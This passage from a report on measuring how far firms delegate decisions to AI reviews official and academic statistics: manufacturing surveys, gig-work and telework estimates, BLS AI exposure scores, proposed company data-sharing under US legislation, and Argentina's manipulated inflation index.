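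An agency will therefore ask firms how they make decisions, and can require an answer. The Census Bureau's *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey*, a set of draft letters to firms, includes a reminder for late responses that the survey "is mandatory". About 78% of factories answered the survey's first round, compared with around 10% of businesses for the voluntary AI supplement. The survey's stated purpose probably helped too. The Census Bureau's *Methodology* for 2021 presents it as a way to study productivity and employment growth, which are ordinary concerns for an economic agency. A campaign for a question about delegation might do better to emphasize productivity than disempowerment.

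The survey's weakness is that it runs so rarely. According to the Census Bureau's *About the Survey*, it goes to roughly 50,000 factories about every five years, "pending funding". It has covered 2010, 2015 and 2021. A question about delegation first asked in the 2021 round, before ChatGPT existed, might still not have been asked again. The Bureau has also folded the manufacturing survey that carried these questions into a broader annual survey, so another round would have to be added to a different survey. The survey has also covered only manufacturers, which leaves out banks, shops and hospitals.

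### Gig work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) added a survey of temporary and freelance work to the Current Population Survey (CPS) five times between 1995 and 2005, then didn't run it again for twelve years. Uber and similar companies appeared during that gap, and there was no official figure for how many people now worked outside ordinary jobs.

Katz and Krueger (2016), in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, tried to fill the gap by putting a version of the BLS questions to RAND's American Life Panel, whose members answer surveys online, in late 2015. They found that 15.8% of workers were in alternative arrangements (temporary agency, on-call, contract or freelance work), up from 10.7% in February 2005.

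The paper's most quoted claim was that these arrangements accounted for 94% of net job growth over the decade. Commentators cited it as evidence that the steady job was dying out and that the gig economy was replacing it. The claim about the gig economy misread the paper, because Katz and Krueger had found that only 0.5% of workers got work through online intermediaries such as Uber.

BLS ran its own survey again in May 2017 and published the results in June 2018. It found 10.1%, slightly less than in 2005. By then the 15.8% figure had been public for two years.

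An error like this can greatly change a claim about job growth. About 140 million Americans had jobs in 2005 and about 149 million in 2015. If the share in alternative work rose from 10.7% to 15.8%, an extra 8.6 million people were doing it, equal to about 95% of the nine million added jobs. If the 2015 share was 10.1%, the increase was about 70,000, or less than 1%.

Katz and Krueger re-examined the evidence in a January 2019 paper and concluded that the share had probably risen by only one or two percentage points. Part of the difference was timing. The job market was weaker in 2015 than in 2017, and people who can't find a steady job often freelance until they do. Their sample was also a problem, because an online panel may attract people with irregular work. The difference was too large to be due to chance alone.

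Katz and Krueger didn't think the official survey was entirely right either. In the CPS, one person answers for the whole household and may not know about a relative's freelance work. When they looked only at people who had answered for themselves, the official data showed a larger rise, and tax records also pointed to modest growth.

The journal version of the original paper, *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger, 2019), is more cautious. In the abstract, Katz and Krueger describe the rise as "possibly as high" as their first estimate. The revision was honest, but far fewer people see a revised abstract than the claim it corrects.

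The Labor Department announced in January 2016 that BLS would repeat its survey, before Katz and Krueger released the results of their 2015 survey, so the academic survey doesn't deserve credit for bringing the official one back. The academic figure went unchallenged for so long because there was no official figure to compare it with.

An early figure on AI delegation could be wrong in the same way. Suppose an academic team reported that 30% of firms let AI make decisions without approval, and the Census Bureau later found 12%. People who had never taken gradual disempowerment seriously would have an easy reason to dismiss it, even if 12% was already worrying and rising fast. An early figure that was too low would falsely reassure people for the two or three years before anyone checked it.

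A team that surveys firms about delegation could partly guard against an unrepresentative sample by also asking the Census Bureau's question on AI adoption, which the Bureau repeats every two weeks. Katz and Krueger used official questions too, but the latest official answers were ten years old, so they couldn't tell whether their sample was unusual. If 35% of the team's firms said they used AI when the Bureau was reporting 18%, the team would know before publishing that its sample leaned towards enthusiasts. A match on adoption wouldn't guarantee that the delegation figure was right.

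### Working from home

In May 2020 Bloom and two other economists, José María Barrero and Steven Davis, started the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which asks Americans every month where they worked the week before. It began with 2,500 people a month and grew to as many as 10,000. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges funding from the National Science Foundation, the Russell Sage Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Market research firms find the respondents online, and the researchers drop people who answer too quickly or, for most purposes, fail simple checks such as "What is 3 + 4?" They then weight the answers to match the CPS on age, sex, education and earnings, so this independent survey relies on an official one.

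BLS was just as quick at first. Polivka, Allard and Sok (2023), in *BLS Measurement of Telework During and Shortly After the Pandemic*, describe how they and their BLS colleagues added a telework question to the CPS. Staff began discussing new questions in mid-March 2020, settled the wording by the end of the month, asked the questions in May and published results in July. That took four months, compared with more than sixteen for the Census Bureau's latest AI supplement. The White House budget office gave emergency clearance and let BLS postpone cognitive testing until after it had started asking the questions.

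So agencies can move fast in an emergency, though gradual disempowerment may never produce one.

The first question was also too narrow. It asked whether people had teleworked "because of the coronavirus pandemic", and interviewers had to record "no" for anyone who had already worked entirely from home before the pandemic. The share who said yes fell from 35.4% in May 2020 to 5.2% in September 2022. In October BLS dropped the pandemic condition, and the share was 17.9%. BLS warns that the two series measure different things, but anyone following only the first would have thought working from home had almost ended. In SWAA, people with graduate degrees did about 40% of their paid days at home in 2022, and those who hadn't gone beyond high school did about 20%.

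The Census Bureau's item on tasks "previously done by an employee" could similarly become less useful as fewer people remember how their firm worked before AI.

The broader telework question took BLS longer. Staff began work on it in March 2022, finished testing in August, added it to the survey in October and published the first results on 27 September 2023, about 18 months after starting. They had to fix several errors, including one in the first month's data file, which didn't distinguish people who had refused to answer from people who had teleworked for 98 or 99 hours. BLS had meant the questions to be temporary but later sought to keep two of them. According to the Census Bureau's *Telework/Covid-19 Data from the CPS*, they became part of the basic monthly survey in June 2024.

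### Why the telework figures differ

The two surveys give very different estimates of how much people work from home. For 2023, Buckman and colleagues found that people worked from home for 29% of full paid days in SWAA and 14% of paid hours in the CPS, after restricting both to people aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000.

Question wording explains some of the difference. In October 2023, a quarter of SWAA respondents got the CPS questions. Another quarter got a version that asked about work "for your job" instead of "for pay" and counted hours in a coffee shop or at a friend's place. The new wording raised the share of hours worked from home by three percentage points, or about 15%. This implies that the official wording produced a share of around 20% among SWAA respondents, compared with 14% in the CPS itself. The rest of the difference presumably comes from who answers and how the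 survey reaches them.

Buckman and colleagues conclude that the CPS figure is too low. They run the rival survey, so they aren't neutral, but some official evidence supports them. BLS draws its time-use survey from households that have already taken part in the CPS. In the time-use survey, 33% of workers did some work at home on a typical day, compared with under 20% over a whole week in the CPS, although the weekly share should be higher. Part of the gap may be because only 36% of people responded to the time-use survey in 2022, compared with 73% for the CPS.

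SWAA does less well in a comparison by education. The table compares its figures for 2023, from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with CPS figures for early 2023, from *Telework trends* (Borkowski and Kaynas, 2025).

| Education | SWAA: paid days worked at home | CPS: people who teleworked at all |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 20% | 6% |
| Some college | 26% | 15% |
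| Bachelor's degree | 35% | 33% |
| Graduate degree | 36% | 39% |

The CPS column should be higher, because someone who works from home one day a week counts in full there but adds only a fifth of their days to SWAA's figure. The two surveys are close for graduates, but for people with no college education, SWAA's figure is more than three times the CPS's. Barrero and colleagues acknowledge that they may reach too many people who are comfortable with technology, "especially among the least educated". A warehouse worker who fills in online surveys is probably not a typical warehouse worker, and weighting can't fix that because it only ensures that there are enough warehouse workers.

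This would matter even more for a survey about AI, since people who are comfortable with technology are also more likely to use AI. SWAA already asks about generative AI, and its estimates of use may be too high for the same reason.

The surveys also show different trends. Between early 2023 and early 2024, the share of people who teleworked rose from 19.6% to 22.9% in the CPS, and telework's share of all hours rose from 15.0% to 16.3%. In SWAA, no education group's figure changed by more than about one percentage point between 2023 and 2024, and two of the four figures fell. Borkowski and Kaynas call the rise in the CPS surprising, since employers seemed to be bringing people back to the office.

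They mention one possible cause only in a footnote. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), interviewers used to introduce the telework questions as being about how the pandemic "affected where people work". In December 2023 BLS removed the reference to the pandemic, which Buckman and colleagues had suspected led people to leave out ordinary telework. Some of the rise could therefore be a series break, although the questions themselves stayed the same. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the introduction separately, so it is hard to say how much of the rise it explains.

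SWAA is also noisy from month to month. The St. Louis Fed republishes the series on FRED as *Work from Home Rate*, which rose from 24.5% in January 2026 to 26.9% in March. A whole year is a better guide than one month. By July 2026 the rate was about 26%, and in every education group the average for 2026 so far was below the 2023 average.

A third source falls between the other two. *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues) reports on questions that the Census Bureau put to more than 150,000 firms in the winter of 2024–25, in the same business survey that carries its AI questions. Employees worked from home about one day a week, or roughly 20% of a five-day week. Seven of the paper's ten authors are listed under the Census Bureau and the other three are the economists who started SWAA, so this is another case of an agency working with people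 who had measured a subject before it did.

### Lags and agreement

These lags measure the time between the academics' fieldwork and the agency's. The agency's first results came later still, and those on the broader telework question came 40 months after SWAA began.

| | Academic measure | Official measure | Lag | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management practices | Interviews, 2004 | Survey for 2010 | About 6 years | Yes on the link with productivity; scores not comparable |
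| Gig work | Online panel, late 2015: 15.8% | May 2017: 10.1% | About 18 months | No |
| Telework because of the pandemic | SWAA, May 2020 | May 2020 | None | Not comparable |
| All telework | SWAA, May 2020 | October 2022 | 29 months | Yes on who does it most; no on the level or the trend in 2023–24 |

The academic surveys were most reliable about differences between groups. Both telework surveys found that people with more education worked from home more and that women did so slightly more than men. The surveys were less reliable about levels, and the only academic figure that caused a public stir was a claim about change over time. People worried about gradual disempowerment mostly want to know about change over time, so they should be especially careful with the first estimate they get.

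### Measures that no agency adopted

These lags are probably too optimistic a guide to AI delegation, because people remember the measures that agencies adopted. Suppose academics launch ten measures. Agencies adopt three of them, after two, four and six years, and the other seven are still private after twenty. Someone who studied only the three successes would expect an official figure in about four years, but a team just starting out would have a 70% chance of still waiting after twenty.

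The three cases aren't independent either. Bloom helped to create the academic measure in two of them, and in the third, BLS had written the questions itself years earlier. A delegation survey by a team with no contacts at the Census Bureau might be much harder to get adopted as an official statistic.

Some measures become widely used without becoming official statistics. The University of Michigan has surveyed Americans about their confidence in the economy since the 1940s, and investors and journalists follow the results closely even though no federal statistical agency publishes its own version.

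In a smaller example, SWAA asks how many days a week employers plan to let people work from home in a year's time, and how many days people would like. Employers' plans have stayed around 1.3 to 1.5 days, and people who can work from home want about half a day more than they get. The CPS telework questions cover neither plans nor wishes, although both would help predict where telework is heading.

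BLS has a general reason to avoid questions like these. Polivka and colleagues explain that the CPS asks unemployed people what they have done rather than what they want, because what they want might change from day to day. Asking whether a firm could take refund decisions back from its AI system might also seem too subjective, since most firms would have to guess. Academics may therefore have to keep measuring whether firms could take decisions back, even if an agency agrees to count the decisions.

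## AI exposure scores: academic measures published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a table that sorts 831 occupations into four groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do an occupation's tasks or help with them. BLS made the table by combining five sets of exposure scores that academics and AI companies had already released, without surveying anyone itself. One of those sets first appeared as a preprint in March 2023.

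The preprint took 41 months to reach an official table, compared with 500 days (about 16 months) for the Census Bureau's latest AI questions. But BLS didn't have to test wording or collect answers from businesses. Adopting a score like this therefore costs an agency much less than adding a survey question, but exposure scores are a poor guide to AI delegation.

### How to score an occupation

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, describe a method they published in 2021. They started with ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities that the Department of Labor uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. People recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure,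 A. An occupation's score is an average of these exposures, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each ability is in the job:

score = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Suppose oral comprehension has an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 2. A job where their weights are 9 and 1 would score 5.6, while a job where their weights are equal would score 4.

Judges came sixth in the original ranking because their work involves reading, listening and reasoning. Their rank is not evidence that AI decides any cases. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI replaces workers or helps them. For example, telemarketers, who top the version of the ranking for language models, might get live prompts from AI during calls or lose their jobs to it.

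*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates tasks instead of abilities. Both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 19,265 task descriptions from the same government database. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. It scores 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that the database lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplementary ones.

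Here is how a refund clerk might score, with invented tasks and ratings:

| Task | Type | Could AI halve the time? | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to customers | Core | Yes, a chatbot alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Decide whether to pay a refund | Core | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Inspect returned goods | Core | No | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Update customer records | Supplementary | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
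| Train new clerks | Supplementary | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **8** | **3.5** |

Dividing 3.5 by 8 gives a score of 0.44, which is above the mean across all occupations (0.30 when people did the rating and 0.34 when GPT-4 did).

The clerk's score would be the same 0.44 at a shop that has never used AI, a shop where AI recommends an answer and the clerk decides, and a shop where AI pays refunds without review. The score measures what AI could do in the occupation, so it doesn't measure what any of these shops has delegated.

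The ratings may also be least reliable for the tasks that matter most for delegation. People and GPT-4 agreed only about two thirds of the time on this version of the score. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both tended to have trouble rating tasks where rules or customs call for human judgment, such as making decisions.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects the returns to schooling and experience, argues that the time-saving test includes a judgment about substitution that Felten's method avoids. Eloundou and colleagues say their score doesn't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. Whichever is right, a worker who saves time on a task by using AI may still make the decision.

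### From research tool to official table

BLS projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations and updates the projections every year. According to the BLS staff poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff first used Felten's AI exposure scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to research. They then looked for evidence about each occupation and changed its projection only if they found that evidence convincing.

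In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) expected, for example, that AI would produce initial payout estimates for insurance claims, and BLS projected 4.4% fewer claims adjusters in 2033 than in 2023. But an insurer could cut its adjusters by half and still have a person approve every payout. It could also keep them all, move them to other work and let AI pay claims by itself. Neither the exposure score nor the job projection would show which of these had happened.

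The BLS approach also has trouble with fast change. Machovec and colleagues accept that the projection methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change", and cite the people who developed photographs. BLS projected that their jobs would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, but the jobs fell by two thirds.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 table, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, gave exposure scores a more public role. It lists five sources. Three are sets of theoretical scores, from Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, use records of what people do with AI, so an official BLS product now includes company usage data.

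| Source | What it measures | Who or what did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | How AI applications relate to human abilities | People recruited online |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time a task takes | People familiar with language models, and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same, using the same framework | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Work-related use of Claude, matched to tasks | Claude |
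| Microsoft | Use of its Copilot assistant, matched to work activities | Three GPT models |

BLS ranked every occupation within each source, because the raw scores use different scales. Some sources didn't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. An algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories called low, moderate, high and very high.

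Suppose refund clerks rank above 70% of occupations on Eloundou's score, 75% on Eisfeldt's and 90% on Felten's. Their theoretical median is 75%. If they ranked above only 10% on Felten's score, the median would still be 70%. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so Felten's score can't move it outside the range set by Eloundou's and Eisfeldt's scores, which share a framework.

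Anthropic's measure also depends on the 2023 ratings, since it counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that AI could speed up. The usage data is therefore not a fully independent check on the theory. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) argues that a similar hybrid score can't serve as independent evidence of adoption because it is partly based on theoretical exposure.

### What the categories leave out

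BLS says that the categories don't separate automation from augmentation. A very high rating could mean that people in an occupation get a lot of help from AI, that AI does much of their work, or both. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top group. But BLS projects that employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

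The table includes some information about automation, because Anthropic gives more weight to tasks that people mostly hand over to Claude than to tasks they work on with it. But BLS turned Anthropic's scores into ranks and combined them with Microsoft's, so nobody can recover this information from an occupation's category. Even if they could, it would be an imperfect guide to delegation, since people can still check work they have handed over.

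The two companies' usage measures are also limited because, as BLS notes, they don't directly show whether workers in a particular occupation used AI on the job. For example, a property manager who asks Claude to draft a lease might raise the exposure score for lawyers, because drafting leases is a lawyer's task.

The categories can't show a trend for the whole economy, which is the biggest problem for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. They only rank occupations against each other, so if AI took over twice as many decisions in every occupation, all the ranks could stay the same. The four groups are also almost equal in size, with 213 occupations in the lowest and 206 in each of the others, according to Infobae's *La IA no afecta por igual a todos los trabajos* (2026). "Very high" therefore means roughly the top quarter of occupations, regardless of how much AI can do.

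The inputs are also ageing. The theoretical scores assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, before companies sold agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. Even if BLS updates the exposure table with its next employment projections, planned for 2027, the newer inputs would produce new ranks but still wouldn't provide a total.

Academics who can afford to survey only a few hundred firms could still use the scores to pick occupations for closer study, as BLS first did. They could then ask those firms who makes the decisions.

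### Company data for the government

BLS built its table from figures that anyone could download. Its parent, the Department of Labor, is also asking companies for unpublished data. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the department is to set up an AI Workforce Hub to combine public and private data on AI and work. Taylor Stockton, a department official, hoped it would become "the central source of truth" on the subject, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*.

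The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Many of the others are recruitment, payroll or training businesses, such as Indeed, Randstad and Workday, which fits the hub's focus on jobs, skills, AI adoption and productivity. Its stated aims do not cover who makes decisions.

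Some partners could help with that if the department asked. Walmart presumably knows which of its stock and pricing decisions take effect without a person's approval. Mastercard handles payments, so it might be able to count purchases that AI agents make for their owners. That would be a step towards the figure for unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues want.

In August 2026 the acting Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling, described data-sharing deals with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others. "The government does not have the data," he told Axios in *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*. He overstated the gap, since the Census Bureau had just collected answers about AI from 117,000 businesses, but he is right that no agency can see how people use ChatGPT hour by hour. He said the department would publish its findings, but outsiders might still be unable to check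 the underlying data.

The deals are voluntary. *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from the business research group The Conference Board, warns that the participating companies may not represent the economy and that those where AI's effects on workers are most sensitive may decline. For example, a company that had let AI dismiss staff without review would have good reason to stay out.

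### The Workforce Transparency Act

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S.4476) in the U.S. Senate on 30 April 2026. Under the bill, AI providers and their business customers could voluntarily send the department totals showing how people use AI for broad activities such as writing, coding and research, broken down by place and age. The department would put the combined figures in a public database.

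The figures could be quite recent, because companies could submit data once it was 91 days old. A company's first submission would also cover the previous two years, so the database would start with some history, which a new survey question could not provide.

But companies would have a lot of control:

- They could choose not to take part, and federal agencies could not hold that against them.
- They would have to leave out anything their contracts or privacy policies protect from disclosure.
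- The department could not show which company any figure came from, and the public could not obtain the submissions under the Freedom of Information Act.
- The department could ask a court for an injunction if a company knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data, but the bill contains no fines.

The ban on naming companies would make trends hard to interpret. If a second company joined and its users did little coding, the combined share for coding would fall even if nobody had changed how they use AI. The department could explain that a company had joined, but it couldn't publish the two companies' figures separately.

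The bill also excludes AI systems that a firm designs mainly for its own use and those with a single narrow technical function. It would probably not cover a bank's own loan-approval system, even one that decided thousands of applications a day, but it would cover a chatbot that helps the bank's staff write emails.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also support it. The group's chief executive called the bill a first step and said "we cannot stop there". The companies may want better data, but they also have little to lose from a law that lets them decide what to report. In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate committee that covers labour, according to LegiScan's *Workforce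 Transparency Act of 2026*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

A competing bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, relies less on companies' goodwill. It would also encourage voluntary sharing, but it would add questions on AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center suggested linking firms' survey answers to records of their hiring and wages. Officials could then check what companies report about jobs, though no equivalent records exist for who approved a refund.

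### Would the figures be independent?

It is reasonable to call the BLS exposure table independent. BLS sells no AI, chose its own formula, and published its method and a long list of the table's limitations. All five inputs were free to the public when BLS compiled them, so a sceptic could check most of the work.

Even so, BLS relied heavily on AI companies. Three of the four people who wrote the Eloundou preprint worked at OpenAI, so AI companies' staff helped produce three of the five sources. Language models did some or all of the rating in four of the five. Anthropic also supplies half of the usage evidence. If Anthropic changed its method and refund clerks rose from the 40th to the 80th percentile in its data but stayed at the 60th in Microsoft's, their official usage rank would rise from 50% to 70%. If BLS distrusted the change, it could drop Anthropic's data, but it would then have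 only Microsoft's usage data.

Figures from the Hub or the Workforce Transparency Act would be less independent. An agency can follow professional rules when it adds up the data it receives and still not know what a company left out. Kuznets also relied on companies' figures in 1934, but those came from tax returns that the law required. Under S.4476, a company could submit data for two years that made it look good and then stop reporting.

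Another problem with the Hub is that the department runs it, rather than a statistical agency. Sonderling has already said he expects AI to help workers more than it replaces them. He may be right, but people who disagree will want to know who chose the figures. The Act would be better in this respect because the Commissioner of Labor Statistics would help run it.

Government involvement could still make company data more useful. S.4476 would have the department issue standard reporting formats and set the categories of AI use after public comment. Advocates could ask the department to add a line for actions that AI takes without a person's approval. Companies could then report delegation using a common definition, which Pistillo and colleagues found missing even among the leading developers. The bill's list of data is open-ended, so a company could submit such a figure voluntarily. It could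 also publish the figure without waiting for the bill, as Anthropic did when it estimated how often people oversee its customers' agents.

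## When official figures lose trust: Argentina's inflation index and US labour statistics

People who want an official figure on AI delegation usually assume that others will believe it, because a statistical agency has no stake in the result. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) lists ten principles to protect that independence. Under these, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, explain them to the public, release figures impartially and keep individual answers confidential. They may also object when others misuse their figures. The General Assembly stressed that countries need laws to guarantee the principles, but it created no penalty for breaking them.

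Distrust of official figures turned out to be justified in Argentina, but many people distrust them even in ordinary times. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) cites a 2009 survey in which only 44% of Europeans tended to trust official statistics on growth, inflation and unemployment. In an American survey, the 32% of people who distrusted official inflation figures expected, on average, about 1.5 times as much inflation as those who trusted them.

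### Argentina's government takes over the index

Inflation in Argentina reached 12.3% in 2005. In 2006 the government pressed the national statistics institute, INDEC, to change its methods in ways that would lower the figure. For example, it wanted INDEC to use the official prices of price-controlled goods even when shops had none to sell. It also wanted to know which shops INDEC collected prices from, and Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, tried to see data protected by confidentiality laws. A bank that lets AI refuse loans without review would be reluctant to admit this to a statistical agency if it thought a minister might read its answer.

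In early 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the team that calculated the consumer price index, and replaced her with Moreno's assistant. Bevacqua says she had refused requests to manipulate the figures. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), she ended up in the economy ministry's library on a much lower salary. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February, the first month under the new management. INDEC also stopped publishing several of its more detailed series and never explained its "methodological changes". Its employees told the public what had happened and began holding monthly protests.

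Low inflation figures saved the government money on bonds whose payments rose with inflation. But its own pension funds held most of those bonds, and lenders soon demanded much higher interest on new debt. The economist Alberto Cavallo thinks the government probably wanted to hide a rise in prices that it expected to be brief, and then found it harder every year to admit what it had done.

### An index from supermarket websites

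In March 2008 Cavallo started a website that tracked Argentine prices independently, using a method described in *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013). Every day a program visited the website of the country's largest supermarket chain and recorded the price of everything on sale, including 781 varieties of milk. Cavallo divided each product's price by its price the day before, then took the geometric mean of these ratios within each category. He multiplied the daily means together to get an index for each category, and averaged the category indexes using INDEC's weights.

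Suppose the shop sells two kinds of milk. One goes from 10 pesos to 11 and the other stays the same, so the price ratios are 1.10 and 1.00. Their geometric mean is √(1.10 × 1.00), or about 1.049, a rise of 4.9%. If soap prices don't change and milk has three times the weight of soap, the combined index rises by (3 × 4.9% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or about 3.7%.

Cavallo did almost the same for four other countries and compared each online index with the official prices for similar goods. He gives these average annual rates for October 2007 to March 2011:

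| Country | Online index | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The averages also nearly matched in Brazil and Colombia. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index rose by more than 100% and the official one by 35%.

The results from other countries are the main reason to believe the Argentine result. If supermarket websites exaggerated inflation, they should have done so in Chile too. Venezuela had very high inflation, yet its online rate was slightly below the official one, so the method didn't automatically make a government with high inflation look dishonest.

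Cavallo also tested other explanations. Prices at a second, smaller supermarket with richer customers rose much faster than INDEC's index, as did an index of only price-controlled goods. He then recreated the basic food basket that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, matching 45 products, and found that its cost had risen by 91% by March 2011, compared with 31% in the official version. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food became scarce, the cost of the online basket jumped, while the cost of INDEC's barely changed.

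The official and online inflation rates rose and fell together, and Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of online inflation. This pattern suggests that somebody scaled down the final total rather than altering thousands of prices, and only a handful of people would have needed to know. That is a guess, and Cavallo calls the exact method an open question.

Cavallo's index covered food, drink and household goods, which made up just under half of the weight in the official index, but not rent or bus fares. He compared it with the official figures for the same goods, so these omissions can't explain the gap. The government couldn't interfere with the data collection, because the program could run from abroad. In February 2012 *The Economist* stopped printing Argentina's official inflation figures and switched to an index from PriceStats, a private company that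 grew out of his project.

### Fines, censure and repair

The government dismissed private estimates as based on small, unrepresentative samples. In February 2011 Moreno ordered consultancies to reveal their methods, and most refused. He then fined them under a law on deceptive commercial practices, according to Business Recorder's *Argentina fines economists over price data* (2011). By July at least nine firms had each received fines of 500,000 pesos (about $122,000), according to MercoPress' *Argentina files criminal charges against consulting firm for publishing inflation data* (2011).

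Bevacqua, who had started publishing her own index, received two such fines. Moreno also filed a criminal complaint accusing her of speculation, which carried up to two years in prison. He argued that her "false" figures pushed up prices and interest rates and so benefited banks. A prosecutor concluded that she was simply practising her profession.

Members of Congress tried to protect the forecasters by publishing an average of their estimates without naming who had made them. This made the forecasters harder to punish, but the figure was also harder to check because readers didn't know who had produced the estimates or how. In March 2013 the official annual rate was 10.58% and the opposition's figure was 24.43%, according to Quartz's *Argentines are now allowed to know the real rate of inflation*. The courts eventually sided with the forecasters. Four appeal tribunals had cancelled fines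 by May 2013, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed three government appeals that October, according to a law firm's note, Marval's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013). By then Cavallo had reported that most independent economists had given in to the threats, and that seven provinces planned to stop publishing their own price indexes.

Pressure from abroad didn't fix the index either. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members must supply it with accurate data, found Argentina in breach of this duty in July 2011 and censured it on 1 February 2013. That day, the IMF (2013) gave Argentina until 29 September to correct its inflation and GDP figures, but Argentina missed the deadline. A new index in January 2014 at first agreed with private estimates but drifted away from them within months.

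Argentina replaced its price index only after electing Mauricio Macri, who had promised during his campaign to improve INDEC and took office in December 2015. INDEC's new director compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the old index. Bevacqua returned as technical director, announced that a new index would take eight months, and lost her job again within weeks. The IMF (2016) lifted its censure on 9 November 2016, after deciding that the new index met international standards.

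That was more than nine years after the takeover and more than eight after Cavallo launched his website. His figures showed people roughly how prices were changing, but they couldn't make the government correct its own. In the meantime, other statistics were wrong too. Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were poor in early 2011, compared with 9.9% in the official count.

### A postponed basket

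INDEC's current trouble is milder. Its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February 2026 because President Javier Milei's government had stopped a new version of the price index eight days before its first release was due. The existing index uses weights from a 2004 survey of household spending. The new version, based on a 2017–18 survey, would have given more weight to services, whose prices had often risen faster than those of goods.

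MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) quotes the economy minister, Luis Caputo, as saying that the new index "makes virtually no difference". He wanted to wait until inflation was firmly under control, and officials argued that changing the index sooner could cause political speculation about whether inflation had really fallen. The worry is legitimate, because any new method creates a break in the series. But stopping the release caused plenty of speculation anyway, and if the change made almost no difference, the government had little reason to overrule its statisticians. Five market sources told Miller (2026), in *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling*, that the new formula would probably have shown at least slightly higher inflation.

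Miller also reports that official inflation figures now generally agree with independent economists' forecasts, so this isn't a repeat of 2007. The government overruled INDEC's choice of method, but there is no sign that anyone falsified prices. The pressure on INDEC has continued. Camarano reports in *Del festejo al cuestionamiento del INDEC* that Milei, who had earlier cited INDEC's data as proof of his success, began to question its activity figures after economic activity fell by 2.9% in July. His spokesman then accepted that the methods needed updating but ruled out changing them because an election year was close.

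A dispute like the one in 2026 is the more realistic danger for a statistic on AI delegation. To falsify an existing figure, a government needs its staff to keep quiet, and INDEC's staff didn't. It could instead postpone a better question and call the delay a matter of timing, while the old figures remain accurate answers to the old question. Suppose an agency counts only decisions that AI has taken over from an employee, and its staff want to add decisions that AI has made since the business opened. Ministers could delay the change for years without altering any firm's answer.

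### Dismissal and cuts in the United States

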